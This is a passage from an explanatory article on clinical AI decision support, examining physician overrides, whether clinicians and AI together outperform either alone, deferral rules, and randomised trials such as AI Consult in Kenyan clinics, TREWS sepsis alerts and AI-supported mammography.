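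Singh and colleagues propose checking the trained system against patient outcomes in cases kept out of training, and rejecting it if the treatments it prefers are associated with worse outcomes. This is the right kind of safeguard, but it depends on a sound comparison between patients who got different treatments, which is as difficult here as in any other study of old records. They also suggest comparing the system with guidelines and other hospitals, and watching for clinicians who accept nearly every recommendation, since their agreement provides little information.

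The system's mistake may also never be discovered. Once it stops recommending a treatment, nobody can accept or override that recommendation, which would have provided new evidence. The override rate would even fall, which would look like an improvement. Singh and colleagues therefore want developers to track what the system has stopped recommending and occasionally reintroduce those recommendations for testing.

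The proposal also makes a treatment's value depend partly on how the organisation is paid. Singh and colleagues favour contracts that reward good outcomes, and they warn that a system trained where clinics earn more from referrals could learn to refer patients needlessly. They acknowledge that it could also learn clinicians' biases against some groups of patients, and that their design does not yet guard against this.

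### What an override record must contain

Whether a hospital wants to train a system or just find out who was right, it needs more than a count of rejected alerts.

| Part of the record | What it should include |
|---|---|
| Advice | The exact wording, any stated confidence, the alert threshold, the software version and the patient data the system used |
| Timing | When the advice appeared, when the physician opened it and when the physician decided |
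| Reason | Why the physician disagreed, or that he or she didn't really disagree |
| Action | What the physician ordered instead, and whether the patient received it |
| Outcome | What happened to the patient over a period fixed in advance |

The reason for an override is the hardest part of the record to get right. In the 2023 study of interaction alerts, physicians gave no reason for 13% of overrides. For another 60%, they said they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose, so the record should also show whether they did. Singh and colleagues think even ten seconds of extra work per recommendation would be too much for a busy clinic, so they suggest one or two clicks. A short list of choices could separate "the patient told me something new" from "the alert is wrong" and "I'll do this next week", with room for a comment in unusual cases.

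The hospital should keep the same record when physicians accept advice. Otherwise it can't find wrong recommendations that physicians followed or compare patients' outcomes fairly.

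## Whether physician and system together do better than either alone

Good override records can show which physicians' choices were sound, but a hospital still has to decide whether letting physicians override the system improves results overall. According to the *JAMA* paper, allowing overrides makes results worse once the system is better than the physician. Testing that claim requires scoring the physician alone, the system alone and the two together on the same cases.

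Many studies report only whether physicians do better with a system's help than without it. This is easier to achieve than doing better together than either does alone. If physicians are right in 70% of cases, a system in 90%, and physicians using the system in 80%, then the system's help has made the physicians ten percentage points more accurate, but they are still ten points less accurate than the system alone.

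### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported scores for humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper gives its results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

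| People using AI, compared with | Average *g* | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, people did clearly better with AI than without it, but on average slightly worse than the better of the two alone. The result depended largely on whether the person or the AI was more accurate to begin with. Three of the experiments had the same design and used an AI that was 73% accurate. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. In another, people classified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which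 was better than either achieved alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust their own answer.

This fits the *JAMA* claim fairly well. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as physicians do now. But where the AI was better than people alone, people who could overrule it still improved on their unaided scores by 0.74.

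The meta-analysis is only partly about medicine, since its participants included students and online workers as well as doctors. It barely covers current models, because its search for studies ended about three months after OpenAI released GPT-4. In about 85% of the comparisons, people chose from a fixed set of options, and the combination did worse (−0.27). The combination did better when people had to create something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), though that could be due to chance. Writing a treatment plan involves both choosing and creating.

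The comparison with "the better of the two" is also a little strict. When the person and the AI are about equally good, whichever scored higher in a given experiment may have been lucky, and the combination has to beat that lucky score. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular clinic. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors.

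### Thirteen clinicians and a hundred ears

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) reports scores on a medical task for clinicians alone, the system alone, and the two together. Researchers at a Seoul hospital trained an image classifier, EfficientNet-B4, on 7,335 images taken from 2018 to 2020. Thirteen clinicians classified 100 other images as showing chronic infection with a hole in the eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later they judged the same images again with the system's answer on the screen.

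| | Alone | With the system | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otology professors (3) | 78.7% | 89.7% | 95% |
| Senior residents (5) | 65.0% | 93.8% | 95% |
| Junior residents (5) | 54.4% | 86.6% | 95% |
| All 1,300 readings | 64.1% | 90.1% | 95% |

Every group improved a great deal, but none scored as high as the system alone. Across the 1,300 readings, clinicians corrected 384 of their errors in the second session and changed 46 correct answers to wrong ones.

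Clinicians initially disagreed with the system in 499 readings. In the 395 where they then accepted its answer, the final diagnosis was right 95.9% of the time, compared with only 31.7% in the 104 where they rejected it. More experienced clinicians did better when they rejected the answer, but were still wrong more often than right. Professors were right in 11 of 26 rejections, senior residents in 14 of 30, and junior residents in 8 of 48.

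Clinicians in the study were free to disagree with the system, and they introduced more errors than they corrected. The system was wrong in 65 of the 1,300 readings, and clinicians ended with the right answer in at least 33 of those, about half, which is a good performance. They also gave a wrong answer in at least 97 of the 1,235 readings where the system was right. That is only 8% of those readings, but the system was right 19 times as often as it was wrong.

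Part of the loss probably came from clinicians reading the same image differently on different days. The researchers give this explanation for 33 readings in which a clinician had agreed with the system's correct answer in the first session but gave a wrong answer in the second, with the correct answer on the screen.

The *JAMA* paper's conclusion was therefore correct for these images. There are several reasons to doubt that the result would hold in a clinic, the most important being that the clinicians had only the same still picture as the system and no patient. A physician's best reason for overriding the system is having information it lacks, but these clinicians couldn't ask about pain or hearing, move the endoscope for a better view, or learn anything else beyond the image.

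The reference labels also favoured the system. Two otologists had labelled both the training and the test images, and the researchers kept only those on which the two agreed. This removed images on which specialists disagree, and nobody recorded how many. The system therefore learned these two specialists' judgments, and the study scored everyone against the same judgments, so a professor who applied different criteria was marked wrong.

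The test set also contained no completely healthy ears. Most of the clinicians' errors in both sessions were diagnoses of infection or fluid where there was neither, and these errors could be more or less common in an ordinary clinic with many healthy ears. Clinicians spent a median of 3 seconds on each image, and no patient's hearing depended on their answers. Because everyone read the images without the system first, some of the improvement may come from three months of further practice, especially among the residents.

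### Written cases and GPT-4

Trials with language models mostly use vignettes, which are written summaries of a patient's history, examination and test results. In a 2024 trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises the trial as finding no statistically significant improvement in diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 74% for physicians who had only conventional resources. In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues on how to manage patients, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and again did not clearly outperform the model alone.

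Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians in the 2024 trial had not known how to question the model well. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem by writing instructions that made GPT-4 give its own analysis, list where it agreed with and differed from the physician's, and criticise each diagnosis. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six of the vignettes from that trial in an hour between December 2024 and January 2025.

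The researchers randomly assigned each session to one of two orders. Physicians either saw the model's analysis before writing their own, or wrote an answer first, pasted it in with the case, and could then revise it. Two physicians who didn't know the source graded each answer on a 19-point scale that covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

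| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before the model | 82% |
| Physicians who answered after the model | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Both orders improved physicians' scores, but neither raised them above the model's. The gap between the model and the physicians using it could be due to chance, since the model's score comes from only 30 answers. The trial is therefore compatible with physicians lowering the model's score by a few points or not at all.

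Everett and colleagues credit their instructions for the improvement over the 2024 trial, because the model's own score had hardly changed. They may be right, but nobody randomised physicians between the two trials. In the earlier trial, 32% of physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one, so practice might explain some of the improvement.

The overall difference between the two orders could also be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first. This does not establish that the system should go first. When a system scores 87% and physicians score 75%, anything that makes physicians copy it more will raise their scores, and with a worse system the same order would lead them to copy more mistakes. Among physicians who answered first, consulting the model raised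 the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

Going second also affected the model. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of a physician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the model answered first, and 48% of the time when it saw them first, despite instructions to ignore them. If a physician types "I think this is pneumonia" and the model then answers that pneumonia is likely, the physician has not received an independent second opinion. Software could avoid this by recording the physician's answer and withholding it from the model until the model has answered.

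Vignettes leave out much of what physicians do, since someone else has already taken the history and chosen the tests. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and newer models that make fewer errors may strengthen the *JAMA* argument for written cases. Whether they also strengthen it for care of actual patients depends on how often the physician knows something that isn't in the text.

### Following wrong advice

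A physician can also lower the team's results through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. The cleanest way to measure this bias is to deliberately give some people wrong advice and compare their answers with those of people who got sound advice or none. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues did this in a randomised vignette study, using advice they had systematically biased. *AI Consilium* reports that the biased advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that adding images to explain the advice did not remove the effect.

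Researchers who plant errors decide how convincing those errors are, so other studies use the mistakes that a system makes by itself. The headline figures from these studies need careful reading. In a randomised trial of a system that reads lung tissue, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists changed a correct answer to the system's wrong one in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the system was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the rate was 10% when it erred. That is the figure that matters to a hospital where the same system errs more often.

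Wrong advice can even introduce more errors than right advice corrects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the advice, which corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. Time pressure didn't make these changes more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

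Developers hope that showing physicians the evidence behind a system's answers will help them reject the bad ones. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Their system, CORA, is built on Meta's Llama 4 Scout and looks up and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

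With CORA, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 errors and introduced 23. From the published counts, CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the same 736 decisions, so the combination was again more accurate than physicians alone but less accurate than the system alone.

CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians who checked its sources found that at least one supported the answer, and on 65.8% of the other questions. Physicians relied more on answers that a source seemed to support, which misled them when those answers were wrong.

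| | A source seemed to support CORA | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician held firm | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The bottom row contains only 48 decisions, and the supporting sources were not randomly assigned. Physicians whom CORA had already persuaded may also have been more inclined to call its sources supportive. Still, the pattern suggests that citations do not protect physicians from the most dangerous kind of mistake, a wrong answer that a real source seems to support.

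### Do explanations help?

In August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published the largest of these experiments on explanations. The preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reports results for 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Both groups looked at skin photographs with predictions from image classifiers. Some saw only the prediction and its stated confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the important areas, similar pictures, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images.

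The lay people had to tell melanoma from harmless moles. The researchers used the classifier's real predictions but chose the pictures so that each person received 10 right predictions and 2 wrong ones. Written explanations increased the effect of both right and wrong predictions. When the prediction was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 points with an explanation and 8.6 without one. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with an explanation and 14.6 without one.

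The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease from the photograph alone. When unaided, they got the first answer right only 11.5% of the time. The bare prediction raised this by about 26 points and the written explanation by about 18, a difference that could be due to chance. Zewe therefore overstates the result in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's news report on the study, by stating that clinicians did best without explanations.

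Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. It may have, but the physicians had few right answers to lose. The 153 physicians received about 380 wrong predictions. If they would otherwise have been right 11.5% of the time, they would have answered only about 44 of those cases correctly, divided among four kinds of assistance. Physicians who start out right 80% of the time would be a much better test.

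The researchers compared the physicians with 320 medical students on the same pictures, and more of the students seemed to defer to the AI. But the researchers counted people as deferential if they answered wrongly whenever the AI did, so someone who couldn't recognise the diseases in those cases would count too. That also weakens their finding that the most deferential people were the least accurate to begin with.

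Written explanations did have one benefit, which was that more confident physicians also tended to be more accurate. This was barely true without AI. It could help a physician decide when to ask a colleague. A review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, is more favourable to explanations than this study. In that review, 23 of the 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions reported a positive effect. Only six measured safety, and two of those found that explanations made it worse. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI did together.

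Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Showing the AI's answer first increased the share of physicians who met the study's definition of deferential (by 19 percentage points when the AI gave written explanations), although final accuracy was about the same in either order. Answering first probably takes a few seconds per case. It also leaves a record of what the physician thought, which a hospital needs to learn when physicians do better than the system.

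### Sending each case to whoever errs less

With such a record, a hospital can stop asking physicians to review everything and use a deferral rule, which leaves some cases to the physician and gives the rest to the system. Let *x* stand for what the hospital knows about a case before anyone answers. Let *e*ₛ(*x*) be the system's chance of being wrong on such a case and *e*ₚ(*x*) the physician's. The rule is to send the case to the physician when

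*e*ₚ(*x*) < *e*ₛ(*x*),

and to the system otherwise. If some errors are worse than others, the rule compares expected harm instead. For example, a system that errs in 5% of cases with an average harm of 10 units does worse than a physician who errs in 10% with an average harm of 2.

Suppose the thousand invented cases from the beginning fall into three groups.

| Group | Cases | System wrong | Physician wrong | Who decides |
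|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common complaint, full history | 600 | 50 | 130 | System |
| Several chronic illnesses | 300 | 65 | 60 | Physician |
| Missing or contradictory history | 100 | 55 | 30 | Physician |

The rule makes 50 + 60 + 30 = 140 errors, so it is right in 860 cases, compared with 830 for the system alone and 780 for the physicians alone. It falls short of the perfect arbiter's 890 because each group still contains cases in which the other judgment was correct, and nothing known in advance distinguishes them.

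To learn such a rule, developers need the facts in *x* for each past case, the system's answer, the physician's answer without the system's advice, and the right answer according to some reference standard. They can then estimate the physician's and the system's error rates, either by group or with trained predictors. Ordinary records often lack both the physician's unaided answer and the right answer. Developers can collect the unaided answers by running the system for a while without showing physicians its output, but establishing the right answer may require a panel or follow-up.

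Developers can also train a system to complement the physicians it works with. Everett and colleagues describe 2020 work by Wilder and colleagues on detecting breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Wilder and colleagues trained a model to be most accurate where pathologists are weakest and to learn when to hand a case to a pathologist, so it doesn't need to be accurate on the cases it hands over.

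A simpler rule, like the one that withheld K Health's advice at Cedars-Sinai, is based only on how uncertain the system is. It can therefore assign cases to the physician or the system when the other is more likely to be right. If the system is wrong in 40% of a group of cases and physicians are wrong in 60%, the system should handle those cases despite its uncertainty.

There is little direct evidence that deferral works. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis divided the work between people and AI in advance. In those three, the combination outperformed the better of the two alone by an average of 0.22, but the plausible range is −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a loss.

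Deferral can also fail when cases change. Suppose a new laboratory machine reports results in a different format, and the system's errors among the 600 common complaints rise from 50 to 150. The rule still sends those patients to the system because it learned from the old error rates. Deferral now produces 240 errors in total, more than the 220 that physicians would make without the system. The hospital may not notice, since physicians no longer judge those 600 cases and there is no second answer to compare with the system's.

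The physicians' error rate can change too. A physician who sees only complicated patients may get better at treating them, or may tire. A hospital may hire staff who are less experienced than those in the training data. New versions of the model also change the system's error rate, so both rates would need to be measured again for each version.

One safeguard is to keep sending a random share of the system's cases to physicians. If physicians also judge 1 in 20 of the system's 600 cases, they will review 30. A reliable check of those 30 would find two or three system errors before the change and seven or eight after it. A hospital with only 1,000 cases a month might need a couple of months to be confident that something had gone wrong.

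### Second readings and selective warnings

A second reading takes more work but is less fragile. The physician and the system judge every case independently, and a second physician settles the cases where they differ. In the invented example, this adds 200 judgments to the original 1,000. The first physician and the system agree on the right answer in 720 cases, and one of them is right in 170 of the 200 cases where they differ. The second physician has to pick the right answer in more than 110 of those 170 cases to beat the system alone, and in more than 140 to beat the deferral rule.

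If cases change and the system starts making new kinds of errors, it will disagree with physicians more often. The hospital can see this immediately, but it still won't see the errors that physicians and the system both make.

Xu and colleagues suggest a less demanding version, which calls in a second person when the AI's suggestion has substantially changed a clinician's initial assessment. The ear study gives a rough idea of what that would achieve. Reviewing all 395 diagnoses in which clinicians switched to the system's answer would have found only 16 errors, compared with 71 from reviewing the 104 in which they rejected it. A second opinion is therefore more useful when physicians override a system this accurate, although the reverse could be true with a weak system.

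The last arrangement leaves every decision to the physician and shows advice only when the system estimates that the physician is probably wrong. Penda's red alerts come close to this. Suppose the system gives 120 such warnings in the thousand cases. The system is right in 85 of these, the physician in 20, and neither in 15. If physicians accept every warning, their right answers rise from 780 to 845. If they accept a random half, the total rises only to about 812.

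Unlike deferral, a system that warns physicians only when it disagrees with them saves them no time. But they keep practising on every kind of case, and they are interrupted far less often than if the system commented on everything. Physicians may take the absence of a warning as approval, which is a form of automation bias. In the example, the system would not warn the physician in any of the 80 cases where it agreed with the physician's wrong answer.

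## Trials that measured what happened to patients

A correct answer from an AI system helps a patient only if it changes the treatment in time and the treatment works. Researchers can test whether patients fare better when their physicians use a system by randomly assigning who gets its help, then counting deaths, complications and failed treatments.

In a large trial, random assignment makes the two groups about equally ill on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. This avoids the main weakness of old records. Researchers also don't have to settle who was right in each disagreement. But the result is an average over all patients, so a trial can show that a system helps without showing whether a particular override was right.

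### Why chance often picks the clinician

Many trials randomise clinicians or whole clinics instead of patients, partly because clinicians learn. In the 2025 study of AI Consult by Korom and colleagues, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% over eleven weeks among clinicians who saw the alerts, but stayed at 45% to 50% among those who did not. If the same clinicians had treated both groups of patients, they would have applied what they learned to everyone, and the difference between the groups would have shrunk.

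Randomising clinicians has a cost, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results and so provide less information than unrelated patients. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of patients per clinician and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. For their trial of AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues assumed about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a *ρ* of only about 0.006. Even so, 9,000 patients would provide only as much information as 6,000 randomised one by one.

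The result of a trial of AI advice depends partly on how often clinicians follow the advice. Suppose treatment fails for 20 of every 1,000 patients, and the advice would prevent half of those failures if clinicians always followed it. If they follow it for only a fifth of patients, failures drop from 20 to 18 per 1,000. A trial would need more than 200,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, assuming the same design effect. A much smaller trial would probably find no significant difference, just as it would if the advice were useless.

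### AI Consult in sixteen Kenyan clinics

Agweyu and colleagues published their trial in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. Between 22 April and 16 July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use record software with AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o, and 51 to use the same software without it.

Research assistants who didn't know which group a patient was in made follow-up calls on days 3 and 14. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two physicians from a panel of six reviewed each reported event, also without knowing the patient's group.

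In the main analysis of 9,347 patients, treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, however, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, plausible range 0.55 to 1.08). That is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but anything from 13 fewer to one more is plausible.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. A benefit that large now looks unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. Fourteen patients with AI Consult and 17 without it died or went into hospital. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest difference in such events could take more than 100,000 patients. They call the tool "safe" because reviewers linked no serious event to it, but they acknowledge the trial could not rule out rare harms.

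The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

### How adjustment reversed the direction

Without adjustment, the odds ratio was about 1.08, slightly in favour of working without the tool. One likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups were distributed differently across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients had a clinician with AI Consult and 401 did not. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, for instance because their patients are sicker, the raw totals mix that difference with the effect of the tool.

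An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 45 of 3,000 (1.5%) |
| Both | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

Patients do better with the tool at both clinics but worse overall, because three quarters of the patients who had it went to clinic A, where failures are more common. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the problem.

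Something similar probably happened in Kenya, but the article doesn't include the failure rates by clinic that would confirm it. The adjustment also reduces the influence of any busy clinician whose patients did unusually badly.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is still weak evidence of a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, which already favoured the tool.

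### Better notes and a thousand red alerts

The clinicians' notes improved more clearly than their patients' health. A panel reviewed the records of 2,000 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. It was more likely to approve of the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) when the clinician had the tool. But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the panel was partly grading text the AI had written.

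Clinicians' specific actions changed less. They prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with the tool and 79% without it, and they diagnosed new cases of high blood pressure about equally often either way. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 (91.8%), neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42 (4.2%). If a third of Penda's 400,000 yearly visits set off a red alert, a 4.2% rate would mean more than 5,000 such unsafe or inappropriate alerts a year.

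The reviewers considered 71.6% of the clinicians' 1,000 responses to these alerts unjustified. Those responses include ones in which the clinician followed the advice, so the figure is not the share of overrides that were wrong. A diagram in the article gives the breakdown.

| Clinician's response | Justified | Not justified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 180 | 15 | 195 |
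| Followed it partly | 86 | 487 | 573 |
| Did not follow it | 18 | 214 | 232 |
| Total | 284 | 716 | 1,000 |

By the panel's standard, clinicians who rejected the advice were right in only 18 of 232 cases (8%). Reviewers of medication alerts have usually judged a much larger share of overrides to be appropriate. The 15 clinicians whom the panel faulted for following the advice fully may have shown automation bias.

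The panel may have been too hard on the clinicians. It judged them from written records, which were also the AI's only source of information. If a clinician skipped a test because the patient couldn't pay for it but didn't record the reason, the decision would have looked like a mistake. Some alerts were also wrong in ways that clinicians could see. In the survey by Korom and colleagues, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting everything.

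Even if the panel was right, most of these mistakes can't have led to treatment failure, which affected only about 2% of patients in the trial. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have illnesses that pass without much treatment. The null result therefore most likely occurred because clinicians often didn't follow good advice and because following it would seldom have changed what happened within 14 days, rather than because the advice was bad.

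### The earlier study of AI Consult

The study by Korom and colleagues had seemed more encouraging. It covered 39,849 visits according to its abstract, although its two groups add up to 39,579. Penda randomly gave the tool, AI Consult, to half of the clinicians at each clinic. Physicians who knew nothing about the tool then rated the records of 5,666 visits. For visits in the main study period, from March to mid-April 2025, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool than among those who didn't.

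That is one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits, which implies that the raters saw treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool. Yet among patients who answered a follow-up call, only 4.3% of those seen without the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% in the AI group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Both studies found better records, but neither showed that patients recovered more often.

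The two studies differed more in how hard Penda pushed clinicians to use the tool. In the first month of the earlier study, treatment errors were only 4% lower, which could be due to chance. After that, managers coached clinicians, showed them how they ranked against colleagues and praised those who responded well. The later trial added no incentives to follow the advice, so it might have found a larger effect with the earlier study's coaching.

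The timing may also have hidden part of the benefit. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network of clinics. Some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult until that week and may have kept the habits they learned from it.

Korom and colleagues also found that patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere when, in a physician's opinion, Penda had given them inappropriate medicines (7.9%) than when it had given them only appropriate ones (12.3%). For example, someone with a cold may be satisfied with an antibiotic that does nothing for it, while someone who rightly gets none may go to another clinic. An outcome that counts return visits could therefore make good advice look worse.

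Averages also leave out the disagreements that may matter most. In the group whose clinicians could not see the AI's alerts, a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died after the AI had recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs. In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died although red alerts had recommended giving oxygen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Penda's reviewers thought both deaths were potentially preventable, but they knew the outcomes when they reviewed the cases. Many other visits ended with a red alert unresolved, and nearly all of those patients must have survived.

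### Heeded and unheeded sepsis warnings

When clinicians ignore much of a system's advice, researchers can compare the patients whose clinicians followed it with the rest. The best-known example is a 2022 study of TREWS, a sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins University that uses a trained predictor. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts in about 469,000 hospital encounters. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those.

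Adams and colleagues studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics, according to Physician's Weekly. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (18.7% in relative terms), after adjustment for other differences.

Nobody randomly assigned patients to a quick or slow response to their TREWS alerts. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that an alert may wait for hours because the patient's care team is small or overwhelmed, which could be dangerous with or without TREWS.

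Suppose 500 septic patients are on well-staffed wards, where 12% die, and 500 are on overstretched wards, where 20% die. The alerts have no effect. Staff promptly confirm 400 alerts on the well-staffed wards but only 100 on the overstretched ones. Among the 500 patients with prompt confirmation, 68 die (13.6%), compared with 92 of the other 500 (18.4%), so the ineffective alert appears to have cut deaths by about a quarter.

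Adams and colleagues adjusted for as many differences as they could, though the records may not show how busy a nurse was. They described their result only as an association. Later writers have been less careful. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, for example, calls the study a "trial" that "showed reduced sepsis mortality". The FDA has since cleared TREWS for sale, according to PulmCCM.

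TREWS may well save lives, but this comparison can't establish that it does. A fair test would show the alerts for a randomly chosen group of patients and hide them for the rest, much as researchers randomized clinics in the kidney-disease trial. It would then compare everyone flagged in one group with everyone flagged in the other, whether or not a clinician responded.

### Heart tracings and mammograms

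One randomised trial did find fewer deaths. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues (2024) tested a deep-learning system in Taiwan that uses an ECG to estimate a hospital patient's risk of dying. The trial involved 15,965 patients and 39 physicians, and the physicians received a warning if a patient in the alert group was at high risk. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the comparison group, or one fewer death for about every 140 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which patients in the two groups died, was 0.83 (plausible range 0.70 to 0.99).

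The benefit was mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs, roughly a tenth of the total, and those in the alert group received more intensive care. Death was fairly common among this trial's patients, and the warnings identified those most likely to die, which helps explain why the trial could detect an effect when the Kenyan one could not.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it is less clear how the warnings saved lives. If the two groups were about the same size, the alert group had roughly 55 fewer deaths, and fewer heart deaths among high-risk patients would account for only about a third of that difference. The warnings may have worked mostly by prompting another look at very ill patients.

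*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, notes that this was the only randomised trial it covered with a mortality benefit as its main result, and that the trial randomised individual patients rather than physicians. The same physicians could therefore treat both groups. If they moved attention or intensive-care beds from patients without warnings to patients with them, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit. Another hospital group should repeat the trial, because the upper end of the plausible range is very close to 1 and many of the researchers could profit from the system.

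Other heart trials have measured the speed of treatment instead of survival. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes one with 43,234 patients, in which ECG alerts for a severe type of heart attack shortened the median time from arrival to reopening the artery from 96 to 82 minutes. Faster treatment should help, but this result doesn't show how many more patients survived.

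The largest of these trials tested a way of dividing work between AI and physicians. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 Swedish women who had breast screening in 2021 and 2022. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers.

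The main outcome was interval cancer, a cancer that screening missed and that was found before the next screening or within two years. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 (plausible range 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers aimed to show that the AI arrangement was at most 20% worse, and the upper limit of 18% worse just meets that test. ecancer reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. This overstates the result, which is also compatible with no reduction or a small increase.

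Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. The rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, is a better guide to benefit than the number of cancers found, because some cancers found by screening would never have harmed the woman. But it doesn't show whether fewer women died. The trial is good evidence that AI can safely decide which mammograms need a second radiologist, but it didn't test what happens when a radiologist and the AI disagree.

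### Reporting errors and disagreements

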